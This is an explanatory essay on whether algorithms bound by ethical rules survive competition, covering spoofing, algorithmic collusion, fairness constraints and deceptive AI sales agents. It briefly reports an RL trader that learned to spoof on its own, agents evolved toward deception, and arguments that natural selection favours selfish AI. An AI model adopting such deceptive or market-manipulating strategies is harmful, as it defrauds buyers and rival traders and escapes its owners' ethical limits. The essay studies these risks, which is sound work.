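# Whether ethically constrained algorithms survive in competitive markets

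## What a constrained algorithm is and what it means to survive

Firms now leave many commercial decisions to software. Trading algorithms place and cancel orders on exchanges, pricing algorithms can reprice thousands of products in real time, and bidding algorithms buy advertising space while a web page loads. This software ranges from a handful of fixed rules to elaborate machine learning. In *Algorithms* (2021), the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines an algorithm broadly enough to cover both, as a sequence of instructions to perform a computation or solve a problem.

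A *constrained algorithm* trades, prices, bids or sells under a rule that forbids some profitable actions on legal or ethical grounds. An *unconstrained algorithm* does the same task but may take any action that raises its profit. The *cost of the constraint* is how much less profit an algorithm earns with its rule than it would without it. Economists have argued since at least 1950 about whether competition drives out firms that earn less than they could, and the same question arises for algorithms that earn less because of a rule.

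### Three examples

In trading, the standard example of a forbidden profit comes from *spoofing*, which is placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. A spoofer buys shares, posts large bids just below the highest bid, and waits while other traders mistake those bids for real demand and push the price up. The spoofer then sells the shares and cancels the bids. The U.S. Code (2024) outlaws spoofing on regulated derivatives exchanges.

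In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built both kinds of trader for a simulated stock market. He used reinforcement learning, which trains an algorithm by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The unconstrained trader was rewarded for its profit after transaction costs, and it learned to spoof without being programmed to. The constrained trader could take all the same actions, but a detector scored how closely its last twenty actions resembled spoofing, and a higher score reduced its reward for a profitable sale. The constrained trader earned about a third as much as the unconstrained one.

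RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a pricing example from outside the laboratory. The US Department of Justice accused it of breaking antitrust law and negotiated a settlement. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), the software must stop using competing landlords' unpublished data to calculate rents, and RealPage must stop training the underlying models on active leases, whereas an unconstrained version would go on using both kinds of data.

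An advertiser can reach men and women unequally without meaning to. Online exchanges auction each advertising slot as the page loads, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If other advertisers bid more for women, an employer that bids the same for everyone will show its job advertisement mostly to men. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (Nasr and Tschantz, 2019) presents bidding algorithms that obey a *parity constraint*, a rule that an advertisement must reach two groups in equal or nearly equal proportion. In its strictest form, the numbers of men and women reached may never differ by more than one.

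Suppose the employer values any viewer at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. Two men visit in a row. Without the rule, the employer wins both slots, pays 5 for each and gains 30. With the rule, the employer must stop after the first man and gains 15. The constraint costs the employer 15 over those two auctions, and the cost would be different if a woman had arrived first.

### Four kinds of limit

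These rules affect competition differently, because the profit they forbid comes out of different pockets.

A spoofer's gains come from other traders. In Byrd's simulation, the losers were mostly fast traders that predict prices from the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Traders that relied on their own valuation of the share gained slightly. An algorithm that doesn't spoof therefore forgoes the spoofing profit and, if it predicts prices from the order book, may also lose money to spoofers.

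Refusing to coordinate on price, by contrast, may cost a seller little and might even pay. *Algorithmic coordination* means that pricing algorithms hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between their owners. The extra profit comes from customers and lasts only while enough sellers keep their prices up. A seller that refuses to take part can undercut the rest and take their customers. The constraint also need not restrict ordinary pricing much. In the framework of *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), an algorithm can satisfy non-collusion whatever its rivals do, and a seller that charges different prices because it knows demand differs is not colluding.

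Fairness rules require a firm to serve or charge groups alike, and a rival can gain from this without doing anything dishonest. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, a competitor that can identify the customers who cost less to serve can attract them with a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the costlier ones. Economists call this *adverse selection*. In 2021, however, the CMA found little evidence of online retailers openly advertising different prices to different people, and suggested that retailers may fear for their reputations.

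Honesty rules forbid deceiving buyers. A seller who wins a sale by lying takes it from another seller, often an honest one, and keeps the advantage until buyers find out or an authority steps in. This problem has become more pressing with *AI agents*, language models that act on their own in a market, for example by selling, bidding or negotiating. Under British law, a firm is responsible for what its agent tells customers even if another company built the agent. The official guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

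Any of these limits may apply to one firm alone (a *unilateral constraint*) or to every competitor in the market (a *universal constraint*). A firm's disadvantage depends heavily on which kind it faces.

### Profit, share and exit

People who say that ethical algorithms "lose" may mean that the algorithms earn less, shrink relative to rivals, or disappear. These outcomes occur separately more often than one might expect.

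A firm that earns less profit does not necessarily leave the market. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest profit possible. Its survival depends on its position relative to its actual competitors. An algorithm can give up two thirds of its potential profit and still survive by this standard if it covers its costs, at least until more profitable rivals push its revenue down or its costs up.

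Among young firms, profitability and survival can be only loosely connected. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed independent US businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. In a given year, about 91 per cent of the least profitable fifth stayed in business, against about 94 per cent of the most profitable fifth. Profitability did little to explain which firms grew, and it accounted for under 1 per cent of the variation in exit, compared with about 6 per cent for labour productivity. These were small new companies in every line of business, and lower profits may be far more likely to force an exit in a market where software competes by the millisecond. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a less profitable firm will fail.

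Part of the explanation is that survival depends on demand as well as efficiency. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, separates the two effects in data on producers. A seller with higher costs can last if customers seek it out, so a rule that customers notice and value may help a seller survive even if it raises costs.

A firm's market share can also rise while its profit falls. In one experiment in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sold an identical good for 365 simulated days to consumers who bought from the cheapest seller they could see. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they won customers by pricing below cost, and 87 per cent of them went bankrupt. The survivor then charged more than three times the unit cost.

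A firm can switch off a constrained algorithm and keep trading in the same market, so company data cannot show whether the algorithm has survived.

### How selection works

*Market selection* is the process by which less profitable firms or algorithms shrink, fail or are replaced by copies of more profitable ones.

The most direct way for a firm to fail is bankruptcy. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that a firm covers its losses from past earnings until they run out. Whether it goes bankrupt therefore depends on the volatility of its profits as well as their average. The paper cites a result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a string of losses can bankrupt it. A constraint can reduce volatility. Byrd's unconstrained trader made far more money on average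 than the constrained versions but suffered rare, catastrophic losses, probably when other traders accepted its orders before it could cancel them. The constrained versions had no such losses.

Capital also moves before anyone goes bankrupt. Profitable firms reinvest and outsiders give them more to work with, while unsuccessful firms struggle to raise money or even to keep what they have. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, write this as an equation for the wealth W behind a trading strategy:

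W(t+1) = (1 + f × π(t)) × W(t)

Here π is the strategy's return in the period and f is the reinvestment rate. At f = 0, the strategy stays the same size however much it earns. At f = 1, all profit goes back into the strategy. When f is above 1, outside investors also add money after gains and withdraw it after losses.

The last channel is imitation or retraining, which can eliminate a constrained design even while its owner's finances are healthy. Alchian observed that firms facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he compared this copying to biological heredity. With software, the copying can be literal. Retraining doesn't require a rival to copy. If an owner lets an algorithm keep learning from profit alone, it may discover the forbidden strategy by itself, as Byrd's trader did in ten simulated market days.

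### A worked example

In a simple example, a constrained algorithm and an unconstrained one start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. Each period, the constrained algorithm's growth factor is 5 per cent smaller than the other's. After 50 periods it has 0.95^50, or 0.077, times as much capital as the other, which is 0.077/1.077 of the total, about 7 per cent.

That share doesn't show whether the algorithm is in trouble. In the table, the constrained algorithm starts with 100 units of capital, and the circumstances vary.

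| Circumstances | Unconstrained return per period | Constrained return per period | Constrained capital after 50 periods | Constrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich market, all profit reinvested | 10% | 4.5% | 903 | 7% |
| Thin market, all profit reinvested | 3% | −2.15% | 34 | 7% |
| Rich market, constrained profit rate only 5% lower | 10% | 9.5% | about 9,350 | 44% |
| Rich market, all profit paid out to owners | 10% | 4.5% | 100 | 50% |

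In the first row the constrained algorithm has grown ninefold but is small beside its rival. In the second it has the same share but is disappearing from the market. The third row distinguishes a growth *factor* 5 per cent smaller from a profit rate 5 per cent lower. The smaller growth factor is a severe handicap, which in the rich market means losing more than half the profit, while the lower profit rate is a mild one.

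The last row holds only if nobody imitates. Suppose owners take out all their profits, but each period 5 per cent of those still running constrained algorithms switch to unconstrained ones. After 50 periods, fewer than 8 per cent of the original constrained algorithms remain, although no capital has moved.

The assumption of a constant gap fails in real markets. In Scholl and colleagues' model, a strategy's returns depend on how much money is already invested in it and in its rivals. Similarly, if many traders spoof, they might run short of others to fool. In the model of competing investors in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the less rational type's survival depends on how the two types affect each other's returns and on the difference in the frictions they face.

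Luck also makes it hard to tell which strategy is better. Scholl and colleagues compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. It takes about 400 years of returns to establish with reasonable confidence that a strategy with an annual ratio of 0.6 is better than one with 0.5. By the same formula, a gap of 4 would take three months to establish. Selection against an algorithm whose constraints cost it little can therefore be extremely slow, while a large and steady advantage, such as a reliable method of cheating, would quickly attract money and imitators.

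### What would count as evidence

A direct test would have constrained and unconstrained algorithms compete in one market for the same customers or capital, and would track their profits, market shares and exits over many periods. The algorithms should be identical except for the ethical constraint. Ideally, their owners could reinvest and copy one another.

Most studies are narrower. Byrd tested each trader separately in the same simulated market, so the honest one never faced the spoofer. Nasr and Tschantz compared one bidder with and without its parity rule, against competitors whose bids followed a fixed pattern. Both designs isolate the cost of the constraint. But the table shows that we can infer little about survival from that cost without also knowing how much profit is reinvested, how thin the margins are and how readily owners switch.

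Experiments with AI agents come closer. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for simulated upvotes by choosing internet memes to post, and those that made the fewest harmful choices finished highest. But the agents ran on different language models, so the winners may simply have been better at the game. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for the same client and revise their strategies as they compete, with instructions that steer the revisions towards honesty or deception. This design isolates the rule's effect much better. To study longer-run effects, researchers could enter the same agent with and without a rule in the simulation framework from *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026). The framework already records market share, customer retention and concentration as agents compete for users who adapt.

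## The case that competition drives constrained algorithms out

Competition could drive out constrained algorithms even if nobody sets out to cheat. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be a day later. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes course. Similarly, owners of algorithms may adopt ethical rules out of conscience, habit or ignorance, and the market may still fill up with whichever rules happen to be profitable.

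Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, in a passage that *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes at length. He argued that a business prospers and expands when its behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation, while any other business tends to lose resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding to them. Alchian's standard requires a constrained algorithm to cover its costs, whereas Friedman's requires it to match the best available design or receive outside funding. The two standards coincide when competition is so severe that even the best design barely breaks even. Alchian thought that assumption very implausible, and much of the disagreement about constrained algorithms is over how close real markets come to it.

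A constrained algorithm could last a long time by luck, so its survival wouldn't settle whether competition drives such algorithms out. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, and nobody can tell without knowing how many businesses started.

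### How one firm's saving lowers everyone's income

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how misconduct by a few firms can push a whole market towards break-even. The owners in his account value ethical conduct as a *normal good*, which people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls. If a rival cuts its costs through a practice that the public condemns, and then lowers its price, the market price falls too. Owners who abstain from the practice earn less, so they buy less ethical conduct. In Shleifer's first example, one firm hires children and charges less, and its competitors must do the same or go out of business. In a less extreme market, they only become less willing to pay for abstaining.

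In a hypothetical market, several online shops each sell 100,000 units of the same item a year. The price is £10 and each unit costs the shop £9. Some shops then install a customer-service program that talks buyers out of refunds they are owed, which saves 80p per unit. The table shows one shop's annual profit as the market price falls, assuming its sales stay the same.

| Market price | Profit with the dishonest program | Profit without it |
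|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | £180,000 | £100,000 |
| £9.20 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| £8.90 | £70,000 | −£10,000 |

The constraint costs £80,000 in every row. At £10, an honest owner can pay that and still live well. At £9.20, it takes four fifths of the profit the shop could make. At £8.90, the owner must install the program, subsidise the shop or close it.

This mechanism requires a practice that lowers costs, as Shleifer's discussion of corruption shows. When an official takes a bribe to overlook a tax, the briber's costs fall, so competition spreads the practice, and neither side has a reason to report it. If the official instead demands a bribe for a permit to which the firm is entitled, the firm's costs rise and it has a strong reason to complain. Among the practices forbidden to ethically constrained algorithms, deceiving buyers about refunds resembles the first kind of bribe. Algorithmic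 coordination, by contrast, raises prices, which gives a seller that refuses to take part more income to cover the cost of its ethical constraints.

Spoofing can spread through competition for capital, even though it doesn't lower a market price. Shleifer argued that during the technology bubble, companies that inflated their reported earnings raised money more cheaply and could use their overvalued shares to buy companies that hadn't inflated theirs. Similarly, a fund whose algorithm spoofs can report better returns and draw investors away from an honest fund.

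Shleifer considered three remedies and had limited faith in all of them. Public opinion may eventually reward honest firms, but a subcontractor that refuses to hire children can't wait that long. Moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more. Regulation often fails to stop practices that cut costs, especially where the state is weak.

His own optimism rests on economic growth. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and as taxpayers who fund enforcement. He also thinks that growth improves people's ideas of what is ethical, replacing tribal loyalties with norms that favour cooperation. This seriously qualifies the claim that competition corrupts, but it concerns whole societies over decades, so it offers little help to a firm whose price falls below its costs this year.

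*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a later model in which even markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Software has no emotional response, so this second protection can work only through the people who design and supervise it.

### Why an optimiser finds the forbidden strategy

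The owners in Shleifer's argument know which practice they are adopting, but an owner who leaves the choice to an optimising program may not. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, worked out how often such a program would pick a strategy that later gets the owner into trouble. One of their examples is motor insurance, where a British newspaper reported in 2018 that several insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums for a fictitious Mohammed Smith than for a John Smith whose other details were identical. A strategy in this setting is a complete rule for turning a customer's data into a quote, and the program searches an enormous number of rules for the one with the highest return.

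Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if customers, regulators or others might later penalise the firm for using it, through fines, compensation or boycotts. The program can't see that penalty when it chooses. They write the true return of a strategy as

T = A − C + Q

where A is the apparent return that the program maximises, C is the expected cost of the penalty and Q covers other forecasting errors. All returns here allow for risk. For an ethical strategy, C is zero.

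If unethical strategies return the same on average as ethical ones after penalties, they must look better before penalties, because their apparent return includes money the firm will later have to pay back. Penalties also differ from one unethical strategy to another, which usually makes their apparent returns more spread out than those of ethical strategies. Beale and colleagues use Δ for the gap in average apparent return and 1 + γ for the ratio of the spreads.

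Let η be the share of all strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the program's favourite is one of them. The *unethical odds ratio*, Υ, compares the two:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If Υ is 1, the program is as likely to pick an unethical strategy as someone choosing at random. If 5 per cent of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, the odds of picking one rise from 1:19 to 10:19, and the probability from 5 to about 35 per cent.

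The paper's 2019 preprint includes a simulation with 10,000 strategies, of which 1,000 are unethical. When both groups had the same normal distribution of returns, an unethical strategy had the highest return 10.2 per cent of the time, close to the group's 10 per cent share of strategies. When Beale and colleagues raised the average unethical return by half a standard deviation and the spread by 20 per cent, this rose to 86.8 per cent, giving an odds ratio of about 59.

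Rough arithmetic explains the jump. The best of 9,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages about 3.24, so the smaller, unethical group usually loses when it has no advantage. With the advantage, its best strategy averages about 0.5 + 1.2 × 3.24 = 4.39, and the group usually wins.

The normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme results quickly become very rare. Searching more strategies therefore raises the best result slowly, and the best results of different searches bunch closer together. The ethical group's only advantage is having nine times as many draws, and the lead this gives it shrinks as the search grows. The unethical group's head start doesn't shrink, so p tends to one as the number of strategies increases without limit, however small η is.

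With fat tails, a few strategies earn vastly more than the rest, so a fixed head start becomes negligible and only the difference in spread matters. For distributions such as the Pareto, Υ approaches (1 + γ)^ν, where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. In the simulation, switching to a moderately fat-tailed distribution (ν = 12) with the same two advantages lowered the probability from 86.8 to 50.1 per cent. At ν = 3, the formula gives an odds ratio of only 1.7 and a probability of about 16 per cent. Beale and colleagues advise owners and regulators to check how fat the tails are and to inspect the highest-ranked strategies by hand, because unethical ones are concentrated there.

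The calculation treats the strategies as independent draws. Similar strategies often earn similar returns, so searching a billion variations may be equivalent to searching far fewer independent ones. The calculation also assumes that unethical strategies are as profitable as ethical ones after penalties. If many of them are less profitable, the unconstrained algorithm's advantage shrinks or disappears.

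A program could also be almost certain to choose an unethical strategy and yet give up very little return by avoiding it. In the worked case, deleting all 1,000 unethical strategies lowers the best apparent return from about 4.4 to about 3.8 standard deviations above the average ethical strategy, a loss of roughly a seventh. If the unethical strategies' only advantage is a higher average return, the loss approaches half a standard deviation in a very large search, while the best return keeps growing.

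The principle adds only limited support to the case for selection because its definition of "unethical" counts a harmful practice as ethical if nobody will ever punish it. A practice that does bring punishment eventually costs the owner money, so a program that chooses it has made a mistake about profit. Beale and colleagues cite an estimate of over $276 billion in penalties for misconduct by banks. Misconduct can win in the market only if its gains come early enough that honest rivals shrink, sell up or copy it before the penalty arrives. Shleifer feared that honest companies might lose their independence before investors discovered that their rivals had inflated earnings.

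### Whether algorithms evolve

An optimiser that keeps finding forbidden strategies gives selection variants to act on. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a general argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Hendrycks argues that AI systems will eventually meet all three conditions for selection, which are variation, heredity and differential propagation. They list him among several authors who warn that evolution could then favour dangerous behaviour, including selfishness.

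Selection works against an ethical rule if some algorithms have it and others don't, if copies usually match their parents in this, and if the algorithms without it leave more copies. This doesn't require an algorithm to want anything. Pilgrim and colleagues evolved prompts in a simulated market whose agents never learned what the market paid for.

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, questioned how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI. Boudry continued the dispute in a 2026 article, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. The distinction in its title matters because a breeder decides which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. A firm can likewise copy whatever made an algorithm profitable and write the ethical rule into every copy. The rule then no longer varies among the firm's algorithms, so selection among them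 can't remove it.

Owners who choose which algorithms to keep are also competing. A firm that insists on an ethical constraint may lose customers or capital to one that doesn't, in which case selection happens among owners instead of among programs. Evolution in Hendrycks's sense can therefore remove a constraint within a firm, if the firm keeps versions based on profit alone, or across firms, if the constraint substantially lowers profit and competitors don't adopt it. An owner can prevent the first, but the second depends on whether firms that earn less actually disappear.

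### Whether earning less means disappearing

In economic models, whether profit maximisers drive out other firms depends on what firms do with their money. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley describe their own model, in which firms invest out of retained earnings and only profit maximisers survive. They also describe a model by Dutta and Radner with the opposite result, in which firms that maximise dividends almost surely fail. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting indefinitely, and if new entrants are varied enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that never maximised profit. In practice, some retail chains keep prices uniform and stay in business even though this reduces their profit.

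The most exact results concern traders in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who differ in their beliefs about the future, patience and attitude to risk. A trader *vanishes* if their consumption shrinks towards zero, and survives otherwise. In *complete* markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. Among equally patient traders, the market favours those who learn from evidence and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth.

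Repeated tosses of a fair coin illustrate the theorem. Two equally patient traders begin with equal consumption and have logarithmic utility, under which doubling consumption always adds the same satisfaction. One knows that the coin is fair, and the other thinks it comes up heads 60 per cent of the time. Each arranges to consume more in the futures they consider likelier. The ratio of their consumption therefore follows the ratio of the probabilities they gave to whatever sequence occurs. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, that ratio is

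(0.6 × 0.4)^100 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)^100 = 0.96^100 ≈ 0.017

so the mistaken trader consumes less than 2 per cent as much as the accurate one.

Patience can reverse this result. Suppose the accurate trader values consumption one period later at 95 per cent of consumption now, and the mistaken one at 98 per cent. The mistaken trader saves more, which multiplies the ratio of its consumption to the accurate trader's by (0.98/0.95)^200, or about 500. After the same 200 tosses, the mistaken trader consumes more than eight times as much as the accurate trader, who will vanish.

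The theorem also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, removed those limits and found more ways for a mistaken trader to win. In their model, two traders with the same aversion to risk invest in a stock with a randomly growing dividend, and consume only at the end. One knows the dividend's true growth rate, while the other persistently misjudges it. If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate trader holds the portfolio that grows fastest, and the mistaken trader's wealth always becomes negligible relative to the accurate trader's.

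More cautious traders choose a safer portfolio that grows more slowly. An optimist among them takes more risk and may come closer to the fastest growth by accident. The optimist survives and the accurate trader vanishes if the optimist overestimates growth by less than

2 × (risk aversion − 1) × (variance of dividend growth)

In one of the paper's illustrations, risk aversion is 5, volatility is 18 per cent and true growth is 12 per cent. The limit on optimism is then 2 × 4 × 0.18², or about 26 percentage points. A trader who expects growth of 25 per cent, about twice the true rate, would end up with almost all the wealth. A trader who is more optimistic than the limit allows, or at all pessimistic, would not survive.

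The accurate trader in this model ends up with a vanishing share of the wealth because it preferred less risk, not because it made an error. The version published in 2006 emphasises that traders with negligible wealth can still affect prices significantly, partly by betting on very unlikely disasters, in which even a small change in who gets paid moves prices a great deal.

Later work narrowed the range of markets that reliably eliminate poor forecasters. The survival of optimists in the 2004 model depends partly on traders consuming only at the end. In *Market Selection* (2009), which follows traders' shares of consumption, Kogan and colleagues found that the market eliminates poor forecasters if either the economy's resources or the traders' relative risk aversion stays within bounds, and that this result doesn't extend much further. In *Market selection in large economies* (2019), Massari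 showed that a market with infinitely many traders can even select against those with correct beliefs.

### What carries over to an ethical rule

None of these traders follows an ethical rule, so the theorems apply to constrained algorithms only by analogy. The right analogy depends on what an ethical rule takes away from the algorithm.

Some rules cost roughly a fixed sum each period. An algorithm under such a rule is like a trader with a smaller income, and under the conditions in Blume and Easley (2006), the size of a trader's income doesn't affect survival. The algorithm's owner is poorer but survives, as long as some income is left after the cost.

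Other rules reduce the growth of the capital an algorithm manages by some fraction. This has the same effect on long-run wealth as impatience, and an impatient trader does vanish. The constrained algorithm whose growth factor was 5 per cent smaller than its rival's is an example. Its owner can compensate by withdrawing less money. If the rival's owner withdraws 6 per cent of the capital each period and the constrained algorithm's owner withdraws 1 per cent, their capital grows at almost the same rate, since 0.95 × 0.99 is 0.9405 and the rival's corresponding figure is 0.94. The case for elimination is therefore strongest when the loss is proportional and permanent and both owners already reinvest everything.

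A spoofer can also mislead its rivals. An honest algorithm fooled by false orders is like the trader who misjudges the coin, and it could repair its losses by forecasting better, without spoofing. But the theorems fit this case less well because, as Norman points out, they take the true path of the economy as given, while in many plausible models the state of the economy is endogenous. A spoofer, for example, changes the prices that everyone else is trying to predict.

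The main theorem does not cover an algorithm that is forbidden from making certain trades, because the market is no longer complete for that algorithm. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and accurate beliefs no longer guarantee an advantage. Whether the constrained algorithm survives therefore depends on the market and the other traders in it.

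## The case that competition spares or rewards constraints

The case for elimination holds only if the forbidden practice is profitable. Some unethical practices lose money, and competition favours firms that avoid them. The economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that discrimination is one such practice. In Dewatripont and Tirole's summary (*The Morality of Markets*, 2023), employers who enjoy discriminating have higher wage bills, and perfect competition drives them out of the market.

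Suppose many warehouses refuse to hire from one group, so its members accept £27,000 a year for work that pays everyone else £30,000. A prejudiced owner with ten staff spends £300,000 on wages. An owner who ignores group membership can get the same work done for £270,000 and use the saving to charge customers less than the first owner does.

Some constrained algorithms would benefit in the same way. A hiring program trained on the decisions of prejudiced managers may copy their habit of turning away good applicants. If it does, the firm earns more with a rule that prevents this.

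But an algorithm that learns from profit treats groups differently where that is profitable, not out of prejudice, and Becker's argument gives no protection in those cases. Adverse selection, for example, can make a fair insurer lose money even when nobody in the market is prejudiced. Suppose an insurer charges everyone £500 a year, just enough to cover the claims of two equally large groups, which average £400 and £600. A rival that offers the cheaper group a price of £450 makes £50 on each customer, while the first insurer loses £100 on each of those who remain.

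Group membership can also predict demand. If members of one group rarely compare prices, a pricing algorithm earns more by charging them £12 for something that others buy at £10. A rival could profitably offer them £11, but that won't help customers who never check other sellers' prices. Becker himself thought even an unprejudiced firm would cater to its customers' prejudices if that brought in money.

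### If one firm refuses, another will

Dewatripont and Tirole defend competition even where misconduct is profitable. They examine the excuse that refusing an immoral sale is pointless because someone else will make it, which they call the *replacement logic*. The excuse appeals to suppliers who want to behave well and judge conduct by its consequences, but whose buyers reward misconduct. Buyers may reward it because the harm falls on others, because they want something that harms them, or because they don't know what they are buying.

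It seems to follow that fiercer competition makes suppliers behave worse. Dewatripont and Tirole proved that under certain assumptions it makes no difference.

In a hypothetical example, a shop's sales program can hide a product's flaw or disclose it, and all the shop's rivals hide it. If the program hides the flaw, the shop sells to 100 customers at £4 above cost. If it discloses the flaw, the product is worth £2 less to each of them. The owner would give up £3 to prevent one deception, whoever commits it.

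| What the shop does | Profit | Customers whom this shop or a rival deceives | Profit minus £3 per deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the flaw | £400 | 100 | £100 |
| Discloses it and cuts the price by £2 | £200 | 0 | £200 |
| Discloses it at the old price, and 10 customers leave | £360 | 10 | £330 |
| Discloses it at the old price, and 60 customers leave | £160 | 60 | −£20 |

An owner who can cut the price, and who would give up £3 per customer to prevent a deception, has no reason to hide the flaw, because honesty costs only £2 per customer. Both amounts are the same however many rivals there are. An owner who would give up only £1 would hide the flaw even as a monopolist.

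The general result has the same form. Let *a* measure how ethically a supplier behaves, W(a) the benefit to society per unit sold, and α the weight the supplier gives to that benefit relative to profit. Let c(a) be the cost per unit, and φ(a) the amount by which good conduct reduces what buyers will pay. A supplier that can set its own price chooses *a* to maximise

αW(a) − c(a) − φ(a)

Demand doesn't appear in this expression, so the strength of competition can't affect the choice. Competition increases the number of customers an honest supplier would lose at a given price, but it also makes winning them by misconduct less worthwhile because it shrinks the profit on each one, and these two effects cancel exactly.

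The result holds only if suppliers care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, and if the cost of good conduct is also proportional to sales. The second condition may not fit software well. If a firm pays a fixed sum to build and audit a constraint, and new competitors then take half its sales, the constraint costs twice as much per sale and the firm has more reason to drop it.

The theorem is about what owners choose, so it is a better answer to Shleifer's worry about conscience than to Friedman's claim about survival. The honest owner in the table earns half as much as before, and a rival that reinvests all its profits could still outgrow the shop.

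### When prices cannot move

Suppose a regulator or a platform fixes the shop's price. The owner can no longer lower the price to make up for a disclosed flaw, so the decision depends on how many customers would leave if they knew about it. The owner discloses the flaw if 10 would leave but hides it if 60 would.

The replacement logic changes the outcome in that last case. An owner who counted only the shop's own deceptions would still disclose the flaw, because £160 with no deceptions is better than £400 minus £300. The owner in the table also counts the 60 customers whom rivals will deceive, and concludes that honesty achieves too little.

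In their earlier paper *Incentives and Ethics*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) worked out how suppliers generally behave when fees are fixed and buyers reward misconduct. Suppliers with captive customers behave as society would wish. Conduct deteriorates as competition increases, until under perfect competition suppliers behave as if they had no ethics. A higher fixed fee also makes conduct worse, because each customer is worth more. In the example, if disclosing the flaw would drive away 40 customers, the owner discloses it when the profit per sale is £4 but hides it when the profit is £10.

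An experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), which Dewatripont and Tirole discuss, suggests that the replacement excuse is powerful when people have no price to adjust. In one version, a participant could save a mouse by giving up €10. In another, the mouse could be saved only if all eight members of a group gave up the money, and many more people kept the money.

Fixed prices are common where algorithms compete. Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of free apps, such as search engines and social networks. The companies that run them earn money from advertising and data, and might like to pay people to use the service, but bots would collect the payments. Because the price stays at zero, an app that protects its users' privacy can't charge them less to make up for being less convenient. Online shops, by contrast, can usually change their prices.

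Which supplier has the larger market share also depends on whether suppliers can set their own fees. In a market with two suppliers and linear demand, the less ethical one has the larger share if fees are fixed. If the suppliers set their own fees, the more ethical one has the larger share, even though its service is less attractive, because it charges less. It does so partly to make up for the less attractive service and partly to take customers from its less scrupulous rival.

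### The least scrupulous firm sets the standard

Competition can also stop a price from falling further by driving it close to cost. If the shop in the table makes only £1.50 per sale while hiding the flaw, it would lose 50p per sale by disclosing the flaw and cutting the price by £2. The owner might still prefer that to deceiving people, but the shop can't keep selling at a loss without outside money.

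Dewatripont and Tirole identify an important exception to their result. When buyers reward misconduct and competition is very intense, highly ethical firms and non-profits end up behaving like the least ethical profit-making firm in the market. If one such firm enters a market of non-profits, all of them can fall from the socially best conduct to its level. They cite a study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock (2005), which found that American non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit hospitals put more weight on financial results when paying and replacing managers. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend keeping non-profits and profit-making firms in separate markets rather than weakening competition generally.

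This exception brings them close to the opposing view, since Shleifer's most severe case also involves a firm that must copy its rivals' misconduct or close. The two accounts differ over markets where the honest firm can still cover its costs. Shleifer thought that falling incomes would make owners there less willing to pay for ethics. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that effect but note that a lower fee also reduces the reward for misconduct, so conduct could get better or worse.

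Even the least ethical firm needs staff, investors and customers. If some of them will accept worse financial terms to deal with a more ethical firm, even a selfish owner has a commercial reason to behave better, and competition doesn't remove that reason.

### Recovering the cost from staff and partners

The economist Robert Frank argued in a 1996 book chapter that responsible firms can recover their higher costs by solving *commitment problems*, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each could gain more by cheating the other. A firm trusted by employees, customers and other companies can make deals that an opportunistic firm can't.

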